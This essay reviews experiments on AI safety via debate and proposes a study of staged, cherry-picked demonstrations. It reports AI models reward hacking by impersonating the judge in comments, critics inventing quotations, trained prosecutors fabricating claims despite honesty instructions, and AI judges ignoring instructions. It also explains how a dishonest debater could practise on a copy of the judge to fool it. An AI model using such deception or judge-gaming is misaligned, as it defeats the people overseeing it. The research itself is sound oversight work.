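An experiment could measure how often an honest debater has no good reply. Nobody seems to have run one with staged demonstrations, but several experiments have been similar. In some, the dishonest debater was limited to showing the judge genuine evidence. In others, a debater argued in a manipulative style, or researchers trained an AI model to persuade.

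### Genuine pixels picked by a liar

*AI safety via debate* describes the closest and oldest test, an experiment with handwritten digits. Two programs were shown a digit that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. One program named the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing pixels, four or six in all, and the judge picked whichever of the two digits fitted those pixels better. As in the game with the cat and the dog, the dishonest program could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them.

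The judge was trained to identify digits from randomly chosen pixels, so it treated the pixels the debaters picked as if they were random too. Given six random pixels, it identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time. In debates with six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 percent of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2 and 85.2 percent.

Part of that improvement came from the judge having only two digits to choose from in the debates, compared with ten when the pixels were random. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The judge was then right 74.4 percent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 percent with four. By this fairer comparison, debate added 15 percentage points with six pixels and about 12 with four.

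The dishonest player was a strong opponent. The players tested 10,000 continuations on the actual judge before each move, and a liar who had to commit to one lie was counted as winning an image if any of the nine possible lies would have worked. The honest player still won most of the time, because it could search just as hard for pixels that exposed the lie.

How often the honest player won also depended on who moved first:

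| | Honest player moves first | Liar moves first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 pixels, liar free to change its story | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 pixels, liar names its digit beforehand | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 pixels, liar free to change its story | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 pixels, liar names its digit beforehand | 87.4% | 90.4% |

The player who moves second has an advantage because it can respond to everything the other has shown. With four pixels, moving second gained the honest player 17 points when the liar could change its claim, but only 3 when the liar had to commit to one. This supports requiring debaters to state their claims before any evidence is shown.

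Most of the lies that worked were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think these lies worked because the players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest player couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would need ink. That rule took away the honest player's best reply. The same would happen in the van dispute if debaters could show only jobs on which the two programs agree.

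This experiment provides evidence about unrepresentative checks and very little else, because the judge made no predictions and heard no explanations, and every pixel was relevant to the question.

### Verified quotations

Michael and colleagues used quotations instead of pixels in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued over a question about it in front of a judge who hadn't. The software highlighted exact quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. Most participants were on New York University's debate team. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who had an even chance of arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right in 84 percent of 154 debates and in 74 percent of 96 sessions with one adviser.

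An opponent seems to help against selective quoting. In 52 percent of the mistakes judges made with a single adviser, they never got the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, an honest opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 29 percent, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. These categories overlap, and the percentages come from only about two dozen mistakes.

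A quarter of the mistaken judges ended the debate after a single round, and another 8 percent ended it immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. A judge whose prediction has just failed may also be tempted to end the debate immediately, and the extra round would guarantee the opponent a chance to answer the demonstration.

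In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of hidden-text dispute. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. This is encouraging because it suggests that greater persuasiveness helped the honest side more than the dishonest side. However, Elasky and colleagues point out that debate helps less when the judge can also read the text, so some of the benefit came from showing the judge evidence rather than helping the judge evaluate it. A judge who has just watched a misleading demonstration already has evidence and needs help evaluating it.

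### Human judges and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human judges with weaker AI judges on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which the same AI model argued both sides, and chose again. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

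The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the debate group started unusually low. It finished nine points ahead of the adviser group, a gap that could easily arise by chance, since the published percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

The AI judges' results varied by model. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may be chance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, the debate lowered its accuracy slightly, from 13 to 8 percent. The model may only have been following its instructions, but the result is still a reason not to assume that AI judges abandon mistaken beliefs as readily as people do.

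Using several AI judges may not help if they are copies of one model. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that discussed the case without having to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 18 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, these rates were 19 and 26 percent, respectively. A dishonest debater who finds a demonstration that fools one copy can expect it to fool the others, and any copy that isn't fooled may then be won over during the discussion.

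Even when a judge can verify a result, this protects it against a dishonest debater only if it actually checks. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, and a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of them. In those three pairs, the judge worked things out for itself in at least 78 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. In one of the other pairs, that figure was 67 to 82 percent when the judge heard only from the model that had proposed the answer, but it fell to 16 to 31 percent when a critic joined in and the judge started to summarise what the two sides said.

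An AI judge may also reach a verdict when the evidence doesn't favour either side. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave four AI models claims with substantial evidence both for and against them. The models could answer that the evidence conflicted. They were told not to pick a side in such cases and were shown three examples of the right answer. They still picked a side on 21 to 48 percent of 150 claims from one dataset, and on 24 to 38 percent of claims from another.

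One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence contradicted this for healthy people but included a qualification about lung patients who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A separate panel of three models rated the claim false with an average confidence of 96 percent.

The models had often detected the conflict. Xu asked them in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, and two of them answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly picked a side. The models also picked sides about as often when the evidence was merely insufficient, so they seem to generally avoid leaving a question open. The experiment had no debaters, and Xu relied on the datasets' labels for which claims were mixed. But the result matters for debate because one hand-picked success and one hand-picked failure should not change a judge's belief, but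 they might well change an AI judge's. Since the judge has to name a winner, whoever runs the debate should first ask a fresh copy of the judge whether the evidence favours either side.

### A manipulative style with the same facts

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan et al., 2026) measured how much a debater's manner of arguing can sway human judges. The experiment used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often blamed. Each debater set the scene, made its argument, and then rebutted the other. Both had to stick to the facts of the story.

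The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal so that the debater relied on whatever the judge had heard first, used logical fallacies, used needless jargon, or argued at greater length. This gave 64 manipulated debates and 4 plain ones. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus by identifying the culprit.

The manipulative styles shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 14.2. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59 percent by using such a style. The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but any one of these effects could be due to chance because only about 75 people judged each style. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so they may have won some votes on merit.

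The shift might have been smaller if the researchers hadn't screened the debates. They showed each rewritten debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. This screening is fairly realistic, because a debater trained to win would also keep what works.

However, the researchers left the opponent's turns exactly as they were in the plain debate, so its rebuttal addressed the original argument rather than the manipulative version the judge saw. The opponent never pointed out that the other debater was using jargon in place of evidence. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of a manipulative style when the opponent doesn't respond to it.

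Few judges spotted the manipulation by themselves. After giving their verdict, only 30 percent correctly identified the side that had used a manipulative style, and 11 percent named the style. Those who identified the manipulative side had voted for it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Noticing the style may have protected them, or people who had already rejected a side may have been quicker to call it manipulative.

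This experiment also can't show whether manipulation favours liars. The 8.6 points combine debates in which the accuser of the real culprit used the style with debates in which the other side did. If a style works equally well for both sides, its effects may cancel out when both debaters use it. A method that works better for the wrong answer is a bigger problem for debate. A staged demonstration could be such a method, because a dishonest debater can pick a striking result, while an honest one that draws at random must use whatever result it draws.

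One hopeful sign is that judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, rather than on motive or opportunity, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. But those judges may just have been better at solving the cases. And in a debate with checks, a hand-picked result is also physical evidence, so telling judges to focus on physical evidence could help the dishonest debater.

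### Who speaks first

Liu and colleagues' judges were right 63 percent of the time when the debater who accused the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. The first speaker therefore won 63 percent of the time when right and 59 percent when wrong, so speaking first seems to have mattered far more than being right.

But each story had a fixed speaking order, with the right side first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories where it went second may have been harder. Other evidence points the opposite way. In the digit game, the second player had the advantage. In the study comparing human and AI judges, debaters wrote at the same time because an earlier study had found that judges can favour whoever speaks second.

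Anyone testing a debate format should therefore run every dispute in both orders. The same precaution would work in a real debate between AI systems, since they can easily argue the case twice. If the winner changes with the order, the judge shouldn't put much trust in either verdict.

### Debaters trained to win

In most of these experiments, the debaters were people or AI models that were only following instructions. Training a model to win is a harder test, because the model can learn what persuades its judge.

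Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge that decided its rewards. Without a critic to argue against its solutions, the model learned to get wrong answers accepted, for instance by adding comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as at the start, and the model's share of correct answers peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without one.

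The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers also tried a weaker judge that had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first. Against this judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. The critic easily swayed the judge, even though the judge could have checked these claims against the solution.

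Letting the solver reply to the critic made the weak judge more accurate. This seems to conflict with the findings of Elasky and colleagues, who removed the rebuttals from their debates and saw no measurable change. But their critics were free to agree with a correct answer and had not been trained to win, so a reply may matter most when one side has learned to deceive.

Instructions to be honest didn't help much. Kenton and colleagues told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it whenever the judge rejected one, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. Debate designers can't rely on instructions alone to prevent misleading demonstrations.

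Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to persuade without an opponent. A small AI model played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and a larger one played a juror. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for raising the juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. When that belief started at 10 percent, the smaller of the two main prosecutors raised it by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Fabricated claims per trial more than quadrupled, from about one to more than six, although the prosecutor had been instructed to be honest.

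Wei and colleagues had an AI model look for 42 methods of persuasion and counted 11 of them as misconduct, including false information, misrepresentation and threats. Selective use of true evidence was not among the 11, and they classed framing as acceptable. They also instructed the prosecutor to reveal whatever evidence would do most to secure a conviction. So the experiment shows that training for persuasion leads to more fabrication, but not whether it leads to more cherry-picking.

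In a debate with verifiable checks, a debater can safely pick a favourable result but risks being caught if it fabricates one. Training could therefore push debaters toward unrepresentative checks, especially if the designer penalises only false statements. Wei and colleagues found that penalties more than halved the misconduct they counted but also made the prosecutors less persuasive, so training could favour other methods of persuasion that carry no penalty. Researchers could test this with the same trials, each of which has a fixed list of evidence, by comparing what the prosecutor showed the juror with what it left out, before and after training.

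### The missing experiment

A direct test would need disputes like the one about the vans, where the experimenters know the result of every possible check. In half of them, the disputed claim would be true. Each judge would see one debate, in which one side gives a demonstration, and the experimenters would vary five things:

| What varies | Versions | What the comparison would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
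| Who gives the demonstration | The honest or the dishonest debater | Whether demonstrations help one side more |
| How the debater prepares it | Fairly, or staged to mislead | How much damage staging does |
| What the judge does first | Predicts the result, or only sees it | Whether a failed prediction adds to the damage |
| What the opponent replies | A specific explanation, or a general denial of the same length | Whether an informed reply repairs it |
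| Which checks the judge sees | Any check, or only those that pass an admission rule | Whether the rule prevents it |

Both sides have to give demonstrations in some of the debates. If only the dishonest debater did, accuracy might fall just because judges side with whoever gives one. The general denial has to be as long as the informed reply because length alone may win votes. The opponent also has to write its reply after seeing the demonstration, unlike the opponents in Liu and colleagues' debates.

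Suppose judges are right 60 percent of the time after a fair demonstration, which is close to what people achieved after the debates about science and technology. The experimenters want to know whether a staged demonstration lowers this to 50 percent. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the standard formula for the number of judges in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

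The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the "power") of detecting a real fall. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.5, this comes to 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judges per group. An experiment with 369 judges in total, the number Liu and colleagues had, would detect such a fall only about half the time.

To measure how a staged demonstration affects accuracy, the experimenters can compare everyone who saw one with everyone who saw a fair demonstration. For this, 770 judges in total would be enough, rather than 385 for each of the 32 combinations of the five factors. Testing whether a reply restores the lost accuracy takes many more judges, because the experimenters have to compare the fall in accuracy with an informed reply to the fall without one.

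| What the experiment should detect | Groups | Judges per group | Judges in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fall in accuracy from 60% to 50% | 2 | 385 | 770 |
| A fall from 60% to 55% | 2 | 1,531 | 3,062 |
| A reply that undoes all of a ten-point fall | 4 | 762 | 3,048 |
| A reply that undoes half of a ten-point fall | 4 | 3,069 | 12,276 |

At the $4.50 per person that Liu and colleagues paid, before bonuses and fees, the first of these would cost about $3,500 and the last about $55,000. Judging by the classroom studies, asking for a prediction probably has a fairly small effect, so testing it would take thousands of judges.

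These numbers are correct only if the verdicts are independent, but people who judge the same debate tend to make the same mistakes. If their verdicts are even slightly correlated (0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1), 385 judges spread over four debates provide about as much information as 67 independent judges, while 385 spread over 100 debates provide about as much as 337. The experimenters should therefore prepare many disputes and use each of them in every version. This matters even more with AI judges, because a thousand runs of one model on one debate may all repeat the same mistake.

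### Why the liars have to be good

The experiment could still give false reassurance if the dishonest debaters were bad at lying. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges who questioned a single dishonest adviser were right 87 percent of the time when the adviser was an AI model, GPT-4, and only 60 percent when it was a person. Anyone who had tested only GPT-4 would have thought judges were hard to fool. Michael and colleagues warn that their debaters may also have missed better dishonest strategies.

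Telling a model to lie doesn't ensure that it lies well. When Kenton and colleagues instructed their model to give wrong answers, it sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

A dishonest debater is much more dangerous if it can practise on a copy of the judge. Suppose that under some protocol, a randomly chosen staged demonstration has only a 2 percent chance of fooling a particular AI judge. An experiment that tried one demonstration per dispute would make the protocol look 98 percent safe. But a debater that could try 100 different demonstrations on a copy of the judge would have about an 87 percent chance of finding one that works (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent.

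The dishonest debaters in the experiment should therefore practise on stand-in judges and keep the demonstrations that work best, as the liar in the digit game did. They should also know the admission rule in advance and have time to look for ways around it. Otherwise, the experiment would only show that the rule stops debaters who weren't expecting it.

Honest debaters need practice too, because an unskilled one would make the protocol look worse than it is. They may even need more practice than dishonest debaters. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, even though the same model learned to recognise correct solutions when they trained it to do that instead.
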